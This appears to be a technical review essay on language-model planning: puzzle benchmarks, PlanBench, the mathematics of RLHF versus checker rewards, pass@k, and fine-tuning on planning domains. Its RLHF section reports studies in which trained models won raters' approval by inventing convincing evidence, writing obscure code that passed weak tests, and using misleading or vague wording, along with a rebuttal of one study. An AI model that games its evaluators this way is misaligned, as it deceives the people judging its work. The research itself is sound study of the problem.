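- Checker Jumping: swap n red and n blue checkers along a line with one empty space
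- River Crossing: ferry n actors and their n agents across a river, without leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless their own is present
- Blocks World: rearrange n blocks into given stacks

The models could write up to 64,000 tokens. They wrote more as the puzzles grew, but near the point where their accuracy collapsed they began to write less, even though most of the allowance was unused. Shojaee and colleagues took this as a sign of a basic limit on how far reasoning can scale, and concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities for planning.

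*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) replied that the tests had confused the ability to reason with the ability to write out an answer. It objected that the answers could be too long to write out, that some of the puzzles had no solution, and that the length of a solution is a poor measure of its difficulty. The paper's human author credits Claude Opus with most of the writing.

Tower of Hanoi best supports the first objection. The shortest solution has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 10 disks need 1,023 moves and 15 disks need 32,767. At ten tokens per move, the 10-disk answer takes about 10,000 tokens and the 15-disk answer about 330,000, which is five times the limit. No model could have passed at 15 disks, even with a correct method. A model may also stop early because a full answer would not fit, which would help explain why the models wrote less on the largest puzzles.

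The second objection is that the River Crossing test contains a plain error. The boat held three people in every puzzle with more than three pairs, and a boat that size can't get more than five pairs across. Puzzles with six or more pairs therefore had no solution, and a model that correctly called one impossible would have been marked wrong. The Arizona group avoids this mistake in its impossible Blocksworld problems by giving credit for the answer "no plan exists."

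The third objection matters because a long answer can be easy to find. A simple procedure gives every move in Tower of Hanoi, so adding disks mostly makes the answer longer. A River Crossing answer is much shorter, but the solver has to search for it.

Several failures remain after removing the impossible puzzles and those whose answers are too long to fit. Checker Jumping with n checkers of each colour takes only (n + 1)² − 1 moves. Even 50 of each colour take 2,600 moves, or about 26,000 tokens at the same rate, so the length of the answer can't explain the collapse there. Blocks World answers are shorter still. The models could have run out of room for reasoning about these puzzles, but this seems unlikely because they wrote less as the puzzles got harder.

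Even when the prompt contained the full procedure for solving Tower of Hanoi, the models failed at about the same number of disks as without it. This suggests that they had trouble carrying out the procedure, not finding it. Even a model that got 99.9 percent of moves right would complete all 1,023 moves for 10 disks only 36 percent of the time, and most people would make a mistake at some point too. The Apple results are therefore good evidence that reasoning models in early 2025 could not reliably carry out long procedures in text. They are much weaker evidence that the models had no procedure, and o1-preview's nearly correct 22-step plan is another reason to doubt that conclusion.

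Later models can solve much harder problems before their performance collapses. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* set no limit on output length and found that the best models matched specialised planning programs on new competition problems.

### PlanBench after DeepSeek-R1

Scores on PlanBench have continued to rise. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) tested newer models on Mystery Blocksworld and three other PlanBench sets: Logistics, Logistics with misleading names, and Depots, which combines moving crates by truck with stacking them. Google's Gemini 3 Flash solved an average of about 97 percent of the problems without help. Its scores on the four sets differed by only about a point, so it solved nearly all the Mystery Blocksworld problems, whereas o1-preview had solved about half.

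Other recent models did less well without help. GPT-5-mini averaged 76.6 percent, with large differences between the sets, and Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 74.7 percent. When a team of AI agents wrote each problem in PDDL and passed it to a planner, both models averaged about 90 percent. With the same help, GPT-5.4 solved every problem in three of the sets and more than 90 percent in Depots, but it did much worse alone.

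Gemini 3 Flash's 97 percent on the Mystery problems is strong evidence against the claim that language models in general fail when the actions are renamed. But those problems had been public for years by then, and a model that has learned the renaming can translate them back into ordinary Blocksworld. The score is therefore weaker evidence of planning from unfamiliar rules than o1-preview's 37 percent on problems with unpublished names.

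## Rewards from human preferences compared with rewards from a checker

*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that RLHF and RLVR share an objective, the average reward minus β times the divergence from the starting model, and differ only in the source of the reward. So if we know how well the reward separates valid plans from invalid ones, we can calculate how much either method could change a model's chance of writing a valid plan.

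### What the objective does to a valid plan

Take a single prompt x and treat the probability π(y|x) of each answer y as a number to choose. These numbers must add up to 1. The usual way to handle such a constraint is to add a term λ(Σ π(y|x) − 1) to the objective and set the derivative for each answer to zero. *EXACT* (2026) works through the steps, which it credits to a 2023 paper by Rafailov and colleagues. The derivative gives

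r(x, y) − β · [ log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + 1 ] + λ = 0

Solving for π(y|x) gives π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) times a factor that is the same for every answer. That factor has to make the probabilities add up to 1, so the optimum is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x), with Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β )

The best possible model multiplies the starting probability of each answer by exp(reward/β), then divides by Z(x) so that the probabilities sum to 1. *Learning When to Think* (2026) points out that Z(x) is the average of exp(reward/β) over the starting model's answers. There is only one optimum because the objective is strictly concave when β is positive.

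Now suppose that every valid plan gets one reward and every invalid plan another, with a gap of Δ in favour of the valid ones. If the starting model writes a valid plan with probability p, the optimal model does so with probability

p* = p · exp(Δ/β) / ( p · exp(Δ/β) + 1 − p )

The table shows the result for a starting probability of 1 percent.

| Δ/β | What the reward does | Valid plans at the optimum |
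|---|---|---|
| −3 | favours invalid plans | 0.05% |
| 0 | cannot tell them apart | 1% |
| 3 | favours valid plans | 17% |
| 7 | strongly favours valid plans | 92% |

If raters cannot tell a valid plan from a plausible invalid one, RLHF leaves the probability of a valid plan at 1 percent, however long the training lasts. Even a slight ability to tell them apart may have a large effect. In the standard reward model, Δ is the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers the valid plan. If raters choose the valid plan 60 percent of the time, Δ is about 0.41. With β at 0.1, Δ/β is about 4.1, and valid plans rise from 1 to 37 percent. If raters choose the valid plan only 40 percent of the time, perhaps because the invalid one reads better, valid plans fall to about 0.02 percent.

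Raters who catch only obvious mistakes help much less. Suppose 50 percent of the starting model's plans are obviously broken, 49 percent are invalid but plausible, and 1 percent are valid. A reward that eliminates the obviously broken plans and treats the rest alike can raise the share of valid plans to at most 2 percent.

These figures assume that training reaches the exact optimum and that the reward depends only on validity, but neither is true in practice. PPO, a common algorithm for RLHF, only approximates the optimum, and it learns from answers that the model itself writes. If 1 percent of plans are valid, a batch of 16 attempts contains a valid one only 15 percent of the time. People's preferences also depend on tone, length and layout, so RLHF can raise the average reward without affecting validity.

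The formula also limits both methods in the same way, because an answer with zero probability under the starting model keeps zero probability after training. Lowering β doesn't remove this limit. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), as β approaches zero the model concentrates on the highest-scoring answers among those the starting model could already give.

### Raters with three to ten minutes

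*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when raters find it hard to judge correctness. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote Python programs for competition-style problems. The starting models were versions of Llama 2 7B and DeepSeek-Coder 7B already trained with SFT for these tasks.

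The researchers trained the question-answering model with two reward models. One learned from people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other from general preferences collected on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. There were too few human judgements to build a reward model for programming. Raters in a pilot study mostly checked programs with a few simple tests, so the researchers instead rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem.

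They then asked people to judge 250 outputs from each model without knowing which model had written them. Thirty-five experienced readers judged the answers to questions and had three minutes for each. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs, had ten minutes for each, and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more money for correct judgements.

| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
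|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general chat preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three cases. For the model trained on general chat preferences, *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports that correctness fell by 1.8 points while approval rose by 9.4. The raters used the full three minutes on the questions and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540), so they were not putting in less effort.

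The trained question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less often. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to read but passed the raters' own tests. In one example, its program passed 27 percent of the full test suite and the starting model's program passed 58 percent, yet the raters caught only the starting model's errors.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with true correctness as the reward. Correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell. This suggests the choice of reward explains much of the result, since the same training method improved correctness when the reward measured it.

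But in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report major bugs in the experiment's code, which they say made the setup unrealistic and very easy to exploit. When they fixed these bugs in one of the experiments and ran it again, they found no evidence for the original claims. They still accept that training for human approval gives a model an incentive to mislead people.

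The original paper's table of training data lists the question, answer options and argument as inputs to the reward model built from judgements of arguments, but not the passage. The inputs listed for the question-answering model also omit the passage. If the list is complete, the reward model had to score arguments about the passage without having it as input, and could base its scores on little except how the arguments sounded. The experiment would then illustrate the case where Δ is close to zero, without showing that ordinary RLHF resembles that case.

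*Machine Bullshit* (2025) offers separate evidence that a model can gain approval while becoming less honest. After RLHF, more than 80 percent of a model's responses received the top rating, an increase of 48 percent. When tested as a shopping assistant, the model also made more unverified claims and more often used vague wording, empty rhetoric and true statements chosen to mislead. But the study measured misleading language, so it doesn't show whether the model became worse at solving problems.

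### Separating the prompts from the reward

Comparisons of RLHF and RLVR usually change the prompts as well as the reward, because RLHF tends to use chat prompts and RLVR tends to use mathematics. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied the two separately in *Where and What to Reward?*. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small base model, with the same algorithm and settings in every run. Each run used 5,000 prompts from one of three sets: competition mathematics problems, questions from the web (mostly on science and engineering), or open-ended chat requests.

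The reward came either from a checker, which compared the final answer with a reference answer, or from a reward model trained on preferences, which did not use one. Chat requests have no reference answers, so the researchers could use only the reward model for those. The table gives percentages. MATH500 and AIME test mathematics, HumanEval tests the writing of short Python programs, and AlpacaEval uses another language model to compare conversational answers.

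| Prompts | Reward | MATH500 | AIME | HumanEval | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | none | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics | checker | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Mathematics | reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 34.3 |
| Web questions | checker | 77.6 | 12.1 | 84.2 | 35.1 |
| Web questions | reward model | 78.6 | 11.4 | 78.0 | 47.8 |
| Chat | reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

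Training on chat with a preference reward improved performance in mathematics and programming almost as much as training on mathematics with a checker. Only 4.4 percent of the chat prompts were about mathematics or statistics, although 24 percent were about technology and computing. Training with the checker gave slightly better results on AIME, the hardest of these tests. The difference on MATH500 is too small to matter, since two runs of another setup with different random seeds differed by 2 points.

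The result was similar for the larger Qwen3-8B-Base. Chat training with the reward model raised its MATH500 score from 68.4 to 81.0 and its AIME score from 8.5 to 15.7, while mathematics training with the checker reached 82.4 and 13.5. SFT on 5,000 chat conversations, which trains a model to imitate them, instead lowered the 4B model's MATH500 score to 46.2.

These large gains from a human-preference reward may not all be gains in reasoning. A base model often fails to stop or give a clean answer. On one set of chat questions, the original 4B model hit the length limit on 25.6 percent of its answers, compared with 1.4 percent after chat training. Yin and colleagues attribute most of the MATH500 gain to fewer reasoning errors, which fell from 26.6 to 20.0 percent of answers. However, they counted endlessly repeating and garbled answers as reasoning errors, so some of the improvement could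 come from learning to finish an answer properly.

Their results for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which already followed instructions, suggest the same thing. Chat training raised its HumanEval score only from 54.9 to 56.7 and its MATH500 score from 43.6 to 47.2. Mathematics training with a checker gave almost identical scores, so the two rewards were again about equally useful. Llama is a different and smaller model, which may also explain the smaller gains.

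The study did not test planning. Its benchmarks cover mathematics, science, programming or conversation, and the researchers left longer tasks with many actions to future work. The worked example above also doesn't describe these runs directly, because they used no penalty for moving away from the starting model (β = 0). Without that penalty, a model at the exact optimum would give only the highest-scoring answers, but a run of 60 training rounds is unlikely to reach that optimum.

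### When a preference reward carries information about correctness

The reward models in the two experiments had very different chances of recognising a correct answer. A mathematics solution includes its working, so a capable reward model can detect a mistake without a reference answer. Yin and colleagues suggest that their reward model may have learned something about correctness and good reasoning from its preference data. In the question-answering task, correctness depended on a long passage. The raters had three minutes to consult it, and the reward model may not have been given it at all.

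The programming result from Wen and colleagues shows that a program can also give a bad reward. Their reward came from a program that ran only two easy tests, and the model learned to pass easy tests. How closely the reward follows correctness therefore matters more than whether a person or a program gives it. A full validator such as VAL determines exactly whether a plan is valid.

As in mathematics, anyone who has the rules, the starting state and the goal has all the information needed to check a plan. The hard part is keeping track of the state after each move, which GPT-4 did badly in 2023. A reward model of similar ability would have rewarded valid plans only slightly more than invalid ones. A careful person could do better, but might not trace every move when comparing several chatbot answers. The companies have not published how often their raters noticed invalid plans.

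So Δ was probably small for planning in the chat models of 2022 to 2024, but no one has measured it directly. Even a small Δ can have a large effect if β is small enough and training comes close to the optimum. Yin and colleagues also found large gains in mathematics from prompts that were mostly about other things, which makes the rarity of planning prompts weaker evidence than it seemed. RLHF may still have improved planning somewhat in those models, but not enough to make it reliable.

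RLHF left GPT-4's average on multiple-choice exam questions almost unchanged, which seems to conflict with the 2026 study. The format may explain the difference, because a base model has much more opportunity to ramble or answer in the wrong form when it writes a solution or a plan than when it answers a multiple-choice question.

### Does reinforcement learning add new ability?

In the worked example, training makes valid plans common only because the starting model could already write them occasionally. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can do more than make a model's occasional successes more common. Most of their evidence comes from training on mathematics with rewards from a checker, but the same question applies to RLHF.

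They usually measure this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that writes a valid plan 1 percent of the time would find one within 256 attempts about 92 percent of the time. If a trained model scores much higher than its base model on one attempt but not on 256, training has mostly raised the probability of solutions the base model could already produce.

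Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern across several model families in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems in a few attempts, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percent more problems than its trained version with 128 attempts at each. The researchers concluded that training with a checker made the models find solutions more efficiently but narrowed the range of problems they could solve.

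Lucky guesses could inflate a base model's score over so many attempts, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind its correct answers. They checked 25 of the hardest problems it had solved in a set of school mathematics questions. For 24 of them, at least one answer had correct reasoning, so luck is not the main explanation for the model's score, at least on that set.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found a similar limit and a way around it. Ordinary training with a checker lowered the average pass@256 of five models by 0.5 points. As in DeepSeek's training of R1-Zero, the models learned nothing from problems they failed on every attempt. For each model, the researchers then selected 20 problems near or beyond the limit of what it could solve, trained it on a teacher's solutions and continued with reinforcement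 learning. After three such rounds, average pass@256 was 9.8 points higher than for the base models. The method extended what the models could solve, but some of the new ability came from the teacher.

Training that makes a model's existing answers more likely can still do more than strengthen the choices the model already ranks highest. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, compared Qwen3-4B-Base with a version trained by reinforcement learning on 120 AIME problems. Training raised the score on a single attempt from 10.0 to 19.3 percent, but with 256 attempts both models scored about 61 percent. The researchers tried to get the same gain without training by sampling from the base model in a way that made its likely answers even more likely, but this did not consistently improve its AIME scores.

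The researchers had the base model write the answer, but used the trained model's choice wherever the two models favoured different next tokens. This affected about 4 percent of tokens and recovered 90.5 percent of the gain from training. Making the base model begin with "Alright", as the trained model did, recovered 35 percent alone. Inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule made the base model perform worse, although the trained model used the word often. Training had evidently taught the model which choice to make at particular points, and a simple rule could not replace that.

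With 256 attempts, the combined system solved 67.5 percent of the problems, 6 percentage points more than either model alone. Its lead over the trained model is larger than chance would explain, but its lead over the base model could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues avoid claiming that reinforcement learning created solutions the base model could never have produced.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, argue that training with rewards from a checker creates new ability in a practical sense. If a problem needs five steps and a model gets each one right 30 percent of the time, it solves the whole problem about 0.24 percent of the time (0.3⁵). Raising the accuracy of each step to 70 percent raises the overall rate to about 17 percent. To test this, they trained models from three families only on single operations in invented systems of algebra, then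 gave them problems that combined two to five operations. Of the problems that a model had failed in all 128 attempts before training, 22.6 percent became solvable, with an average success rate of 60 percent.

A model that fails 128 times may still be able to succeed. At a success rate of 0.24 percent, it would fail every time in about 73 percent of such tests. Some of the "new" abilities may therefore have already existed but rarely appeared. The improvement still matters in practice, because few people would run a model hundreds of times to get one correct answer. However, the Llama and Gemma models became worse at some operations they had already mastered.

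This argument applies well to planning because errors build up over the steps of a plan in the same way. Reinforcement learning could make long plans possible in practice by making each step more reliable, even if it didn't teach the model any new kinds of steps.

The formula for the optimum does not rule this out, because it treats each prompt separately. A real model uses the same network for every prompt, so training on one problem can change its answers to others. Training on single operations could therefore improve performance on five-step problems, and chat training could improve performance in mathematics.

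A model can also discover solutions while it trains. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) proves for a simplified model that a basic form of reinforcement learning amounts to SFT on the model's own correct answers. Its advantage is that the model keeps generating new answers, including correct ones absent from the original training data. The paper also shows that the answers become less varied as training continues, which would help explain why trained models lose their lead when models get many attempts at each problem. A penalty for moving away from the starting model preserves variety but can reduce accuracy.

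Yin and colleagues made one of the few such comparisons for a human-preference reward. On 90 AIME problems, chat training raised the share solved on one attempt from 7.7 to 11.7 percent. With 32 attempts, the trained model solved 36.7 percent and the base model 33.3 percent, a difference of three problems. Most of what the preference reward added on these problems was therefore something the base model could already do with more attempts. A similar test for planning would sample several hundred plans per problem from a base model and its RLHF version and check them all with VAL.

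## Training models directly on planning problems

A model may fail at Blocksworld because it had the wrong kind of training or because it saw too few plans. Several groups have tried to find out which by training models on solved planning problems. If a thousand examples can turn a failing chat model into a good planner, the poor scores of 2023 and 2024 reflect a gap in the training data and are weak evidence about RLHF.

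Valmeekam and colleagues ran an early test of this kind in 2023. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on 800 solved Blocksworld problems and kept another 200 for validation. None of these problems were among the 600 used for testing. The tuned model solved 122 of those 600, about 20 percent. The team concluded that fine-tuning does little to improve planning.

But GPT-3 had solved only six of those problems before, so training on 800 examples multiplied its score by twenty. The trained model, which had no human-feedback training, also solved far more problems than the GPT-3.5 chat model, which solved 37. On this one domain, training on a small set of plans raised GPT-3's score more than all the changes OpenAI made between GPT-3 and that chat model.

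### Newer models and larger training sets

In *Unlocking the Planning Capabilities of Large Language Models with Maximum Diversity Fine-tuning*, Li, Chen and Varakantham (2024) repeated the experiment with the chat model GPT-3.5 Turbo and with Llama 3 8B. After fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 Turbo solved 90.6 percent of the Arizona group's test set and Llama 3 8B solved 84.3 percent, both more than the 78 percent people had solved. The table gives the percentage solved on the researchers' other tests. They trained the Blocksworld models only on four-block problems.

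| Test problems | GPT-3.5 untuned | 100 examples | 1,000 examples | Llama 3 untuned | 100 examples | 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 blocks | 8.0 | 65.0 | 98.0 | 0 | 57.0 | 85.0 |
| 4 blocks | 3.6 | 61.8 | 91.9 | 0 | 43.9 | 91.3 |
| 5 blocks | 1.2 | 36.4 | 65.8 | 0 | 19.6 | 46.4 |
| 6 blocks | 0.4 | 15.4 | 34.0 | 0 | 3.6 | 15.0 |
| Logistics | 0.7 | 7.5 | 73.0 | 0 | 2.8 | 72.7 |

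Most of the untuned models' failures were wrong plans rather than formatting errors. Li and colleagues blame a lack of planning problems in the pretraining data. Their result also makes it hard to argue that chat training had irreparably damaged GPT-3.5's ability to plan, since 1,000 training examples were enough to fix it in this domain.

The four-block scores are less impressive than they look, because 1,000 random examples would include nearly all of the 228 possible combinations of starting and goal arrangements, ignoring colour. With five blocks there are about 2,100 combinations, and 1,000 examples would cover fewer than 40 percent of them. Yet a GPT-3.5 trained on 1,000 five-block problems solved 84.8 percent of new five-block problems and 68 percent of six-block ones, so it had learned more than a list of answers. Higher accuracy took many more examples. Llama 3 needed about 20,000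 randomly chosen examples to reach 99 percent on five blocks, or about 7,500 chosen to be as varied as possible. Skill in one domain hardly carried over to another.

*Exploring and Benchmarking Planning Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Bohnet, Nova and colleagues, 2024) compared fine-tuning with many-example prompting, which puts up to several hundred solved problems in the prompt and leaves the model unchanged. Gemini 1.5 Pro solved about 35 percent of Blocksworld problems with one example and 48 percent with 40, and going beyond 40 did not help. GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from almost zero to 43 percent with 200 examples. The best result was 77 percent, by Gemini 1.5 Pro with 400 examples, on problems where a robot finds its way through a set of rooms.

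The near-perfect scores in this study came from fine-tuning. Gemini 1.0 S, a smaller model, solved 12.4 percent of problems with three to seven blocks when given 70 examples in its prompt. After fine-tuning on the shortest plans for such problems, it solved 96.3 percent. The next table shows the results when the researchers changed the size of the problems.

| Fine-tuned on | Tested on | Solved |
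|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3–7 blocks | 3–7 blocks | 96.3% |
| Blocksworld, 3–7 blocks | 8–9 blocks | 81.6% |
| Blocksworld, 3–7 blocks | 8–20 blocks | 34.2% |
| Blocksworld, 8–20 blocks | 8–20 blocks | 67.0% |
| Blocksworld, 8–20 blocks | 3–7 blocks | 98.3% |
| Logistics, 1–2 packages | 1–2 packages | 99.8% |
| Logistics, 1–2 packages | 3–5 packages | 10.8% |
| Logistics, 3–5 packages | 3–5 packages | 63.4% |
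| Logistics, 3–5 packages | 1–2 packages | 98.0% |

Training on large Blocksworld problems prepared the model for small ones much better than training on small problems prepared it for large ones. When the model trained on small problems broke a rule on a large one, it usually did so early in the plan. Occasional errors would be spread throughout the plan, so the size of the problem itself seems to have caused the failures. Bohnet and colleagues also found that the model associated certain actions with certain step numbers, which they attribute to the training data. This association is not a fault in Blocksworld, because the hand has to alternate between taking a block and placing one. The researchers did not test renamed actions or new domains.

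### Teaching the reasons for each step

All these models learned from plans alone. *Teaching LLMs to Plan* (Verma, La and colleagues, 2025) also taught models why a plan works, using a method called PDDL-Instruct. In the first phase, the model trains on correct and deliberately broken plans, with explanations of which preconditions hold and which don't. In the second, it writes its own plans, giving the state before and after every action. VAL checks each step, and the model trains on the results. This repeats for up to 15 rounds. VAL's feedback either marks an action as valid or invalid, or gives details of what went wrong. The model gets no feedback from VAL in the final test.

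These are the percentages for Llama 3 8B on 100 test problems per domain. The single-phase results show how much each phase contributes.

| Domain | Untuned | First phase only | Second phase only | Both, valid/invalid feedback | Both, detailed feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 28 | 78 | 72 | 89 | 94 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 1 | 32 | 17 | 49 | 64 |
| Logistics | 11 | 23 | 45 | 72 | 79 |

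GPT-4's scores on the three domains rose from 35, 3 and 6 percent to 91, 59 and 78 percent with both phases and detailed feedback. Keeping track of the state had been one of GPT-4's main weaknesses, so it makes sense that practice writing states out would help.

The Mystery score is the most striking, since no chat model in the 2024 comparison had reached 5 percent. But Mystery Blocksworld always uses the same misleading words, so if the training problems included it, a model could have learned what "attack" does just as it learned what "pick up" does. Verma and colleagues describe the method as generalising across domains. Their scores show that it works on each of three domains, but to support the broader claim they would need to compare domains inside and outside the training data, and they do not.

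### One small model and ten domains

Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, made that comparison. They generated 40,000 problems from ten domains of the 2023 International Planning Competition, 4,000 from each, and solved them with a classical planner. They then trained Qwen-3-1.7B, a small open model, on 80 percent of the problems and kept the rest for validation. Two further domains, Rover and Briefcase, stayed out of training altogether. The researchers trained four versions:

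- The baseline imitated the planner's plans for three passes through the data.
- The renamed version saw arbitrary names such as a_0 and p_3, chosen afresh for each problem. Renaming became steadily more common during training, and every test problem was renamed.
- The compact version left out step numbers, brackets and the end marker, so "00100: (move truck1 depot1 depot2) END" became "move truck1 depot1 depot2". Software put the missing parts back before VAL checked the plan.
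- The validator-reward version imitated compact plans for one pass and then had one pass of reinforcement learning. It wrote three plans per problem. A valid plan earned 1, a plan that obeyed the rules but missed the goal 0.1, a plan with an unmet precondition −0.1, and an unreadable plan 0.

The table gives the percentage of valid plans, from 100 test problems in each familiar domain and 250 in each unseen one.

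| Domain | Baseline, 1 pass | 2 passes | 3 passes | Renamed | Compact | Validator reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor-tile | 99 | 95 | 100 | 93 | 73 | 80 |
| Spanner | 58 | 100 | 100 | 98 | 100 | 99 |
| Ferry | 84 | 95 | 99 | 96 | 95 | 92 |
| Maintenance | 86 | 94 | 98 | 0 | 99 | 98 |
| Miconic | 74 | 90 | 95 | 93 | 90 | 93 |
| Child-snack | 80 | 89 | 91 | 90 | 95 | 88 |
| Blocksworld | 96 | 50 | 90 | 100 | 4 | 92 |
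| Transport | 27 | 79 | 84 | 86 | 88 | 91 |
| Parking | 10 | 50 | 56 | 45 | 62 | 14 |
| Satellite | 6 | 10 | 16 | 13 | 16 | 34 |
| Average | 62.0 | 75.2 | 82.9 | 71.4 | 72.2 | 78.1 |
| Rover (unseen) | – | – | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Briefcase (unseen) | – | – | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Belcamino and colleagues conclude from the lower averages that the model depends heavily on names and formatting. The scores for individual domains support this much less. Maintenance alone accounts for 9.8 of the 11.5 points lost to renaming, and the average across the other nine domains falls only from 81.2 to 79.3. Blocksworld accounts for most of the loss from compact plans, but the baseline's Blocksworld score went from 96 to 50 to 90 on successive passes. Each version was trained only once, so unstable training may explain some of these drops.

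The renamed version solved all 100 Blocksworld problems, even though each one used new, meaningless names. GPT-4 had solved only 2 percent of problems with this kind of renaming. Training on varied names evidently removes most of the difficulty that renaming causes, at least within familiar domains. The model may still have recognised Blocksworld by the pattern of its four actions and then followed a routine learned for that domain.

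That would also explain why the model had no other method to use in Rover and Briefcase. None of the four versions solved any of the 500 unseen problems. Their plans were mostly well formed and broke few preconditions, even though the model had never seen the rules before, but they looped or wandered without getting closer to the goal.

The validator reward did help in familiar domains, raising the average from 51.9 percent after one pass of imitation to 80.1 percent halfway through the reinforcement learning, before a small decline. Compared with three passes of imitation on the same compact plans, it did much better in Blocksworld and doubled the score in Satellite, but it solved only 14 percent of Parking problems, against 62 percent for imitation. The baseline solved only 10 percent of Parking problems after its first pass, and at that rate about three quarters of the groups of three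 plans would contain no valid plan to learn from. Imitation doesn't have this problem, because the planner supplies a correct plan every time.

In the slightly earlier *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection*, Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (2024) found a small exception to the complete failure on new domains. They trained the larger Qwen2-7B-Instruct on 4,000 problems from each of eight domains. The problems were written in English and had plans of 3 to 16 actions.

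| Test | Imitation only | With reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar domains, similar length | 99.3% | 99.2% |
| Familiar domains, 17 to 32 actions | 34.8% | 41.5% |
| Two new domains | 0% | 12.5% |
| Two familiar domains, renamed | 0% | 0% |

If the errors were independent, a model with 99.3 percent success would still get almost 99 percent of plans right at twice the length, so independent errors do not explain the fall to 34.8 percent. The reinforcement learning used a tenth of the longer problems. It gave valid plans a reward of 1 and gave invalid plans partial credit based on their longest unbroken match with a reference plan. Further imitation training on the same problems helped less than reinforcement learning.

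Huang and colleagues also found that plans could follow the rules without reaching the goal. When they shuffled the order of sentences in the training prompts, the share of plans that followed the rules in the new domains rose from 20.1 to 75.5 percent. When the model also had to state each action's preconditions and effects, the share rose to 100 percent, but none of those plans reached the goal.

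Reinforcement learning produced some success in new domains here and none in the 2026 study, but nobody has isolated why. The model here was four times larger, the reward was more generous, and the new domains were different. The 12.5 percent could also have come entirely from one of the two domains.

A lack of planning data explains much of the early failure on familiar kinds of problem, but supplying the data did not produce robust planning. Replacing imitation with rewards from a plan checker did not produce it either, at least for small models that wrote their plans with little or no reasoning first. Models such as o1-preview, which solved problems written in a newly invented vocabulary, had much broader training and could reason at length.

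### Imitation and reinforcement learning on a small graph

Wang and colleagues, in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, offer a theory of why imitation and reinforcement learning differ. They treat planning as finding a path through a graph in which each point is a state and each arrow an allowed action. Take a graph with six states and these arrows:

- from A to B and from A to C
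- from B to D and from C to D
- from D to E and from D to F

Suppose the training data contains the path A–B–D three times, A–C–D once and D–E once. The theory assumes that the model chooses its next state by looking only at the target t and the current state c. Imitation then fits the data best when

P(next state k) = N(t, c, k) / Σ N(t, c, k′)

where N(t, c, k) counts how often the data contains a step from c to k on the way to t. With D as the target, the model at A goes to B 75 percent of the time and to C 25 percent, because those are the frequencies in the data. With E as the target, it has no examples that start from A. The data shows that A leads to D and that D leads to E, but counting which steps occur together does not combine the two facts, so the model's first step could be anything.

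Policy gradient methods, which are used in RLHF and most RLVR, have the model generate its own paths. If it happens to write A–B–D–E, it receives a reward and trains on that path, which gives it the missing example.

Such training also makes the model's answers less varied, because of chance differences in which paths it samples. If the model always reaches E, half the time through B and half the time through C, each path it samples still becomes slightly more likely. Both routes earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't correct a chance shift towards B, and once C is rare the model seldom samples it again. In the experiments, which used a tiny one-layer network, the model ended up with a single path for each pair of states, and its accuracy on new pairs then fell as training continued. A penalty for moving away from the starting model prevents this loss of variety by preserving the starting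 ratio between equally good steps, such as the three to one between B and C when the target is D. However, the penalty also limits how likely a good step can become if the starting model almost never took it.

Q-learning, a method better known from game-playing programs, scores each possible next state by adding the immediate reward to the best score available from there. This fails if the only reward comes at the end of a valid path. An impossible jump from A to D carries no penalty and is scored by what can be reached from D, and Wang and colleagues prove that all next states other than the target end up with the same score. Rewarding individual steps fixes this, with 1 for reaching the target and −1 for any step that doesn't follow an arrow. For a model at A with target E, the scores then settle as follows.

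| Next state | Arrow from A? | Leads to E? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | yes | yes | 1 |
| C | yes | yes | 1 |
| D | no | yes | 0 |
| F | no | no | −1 |

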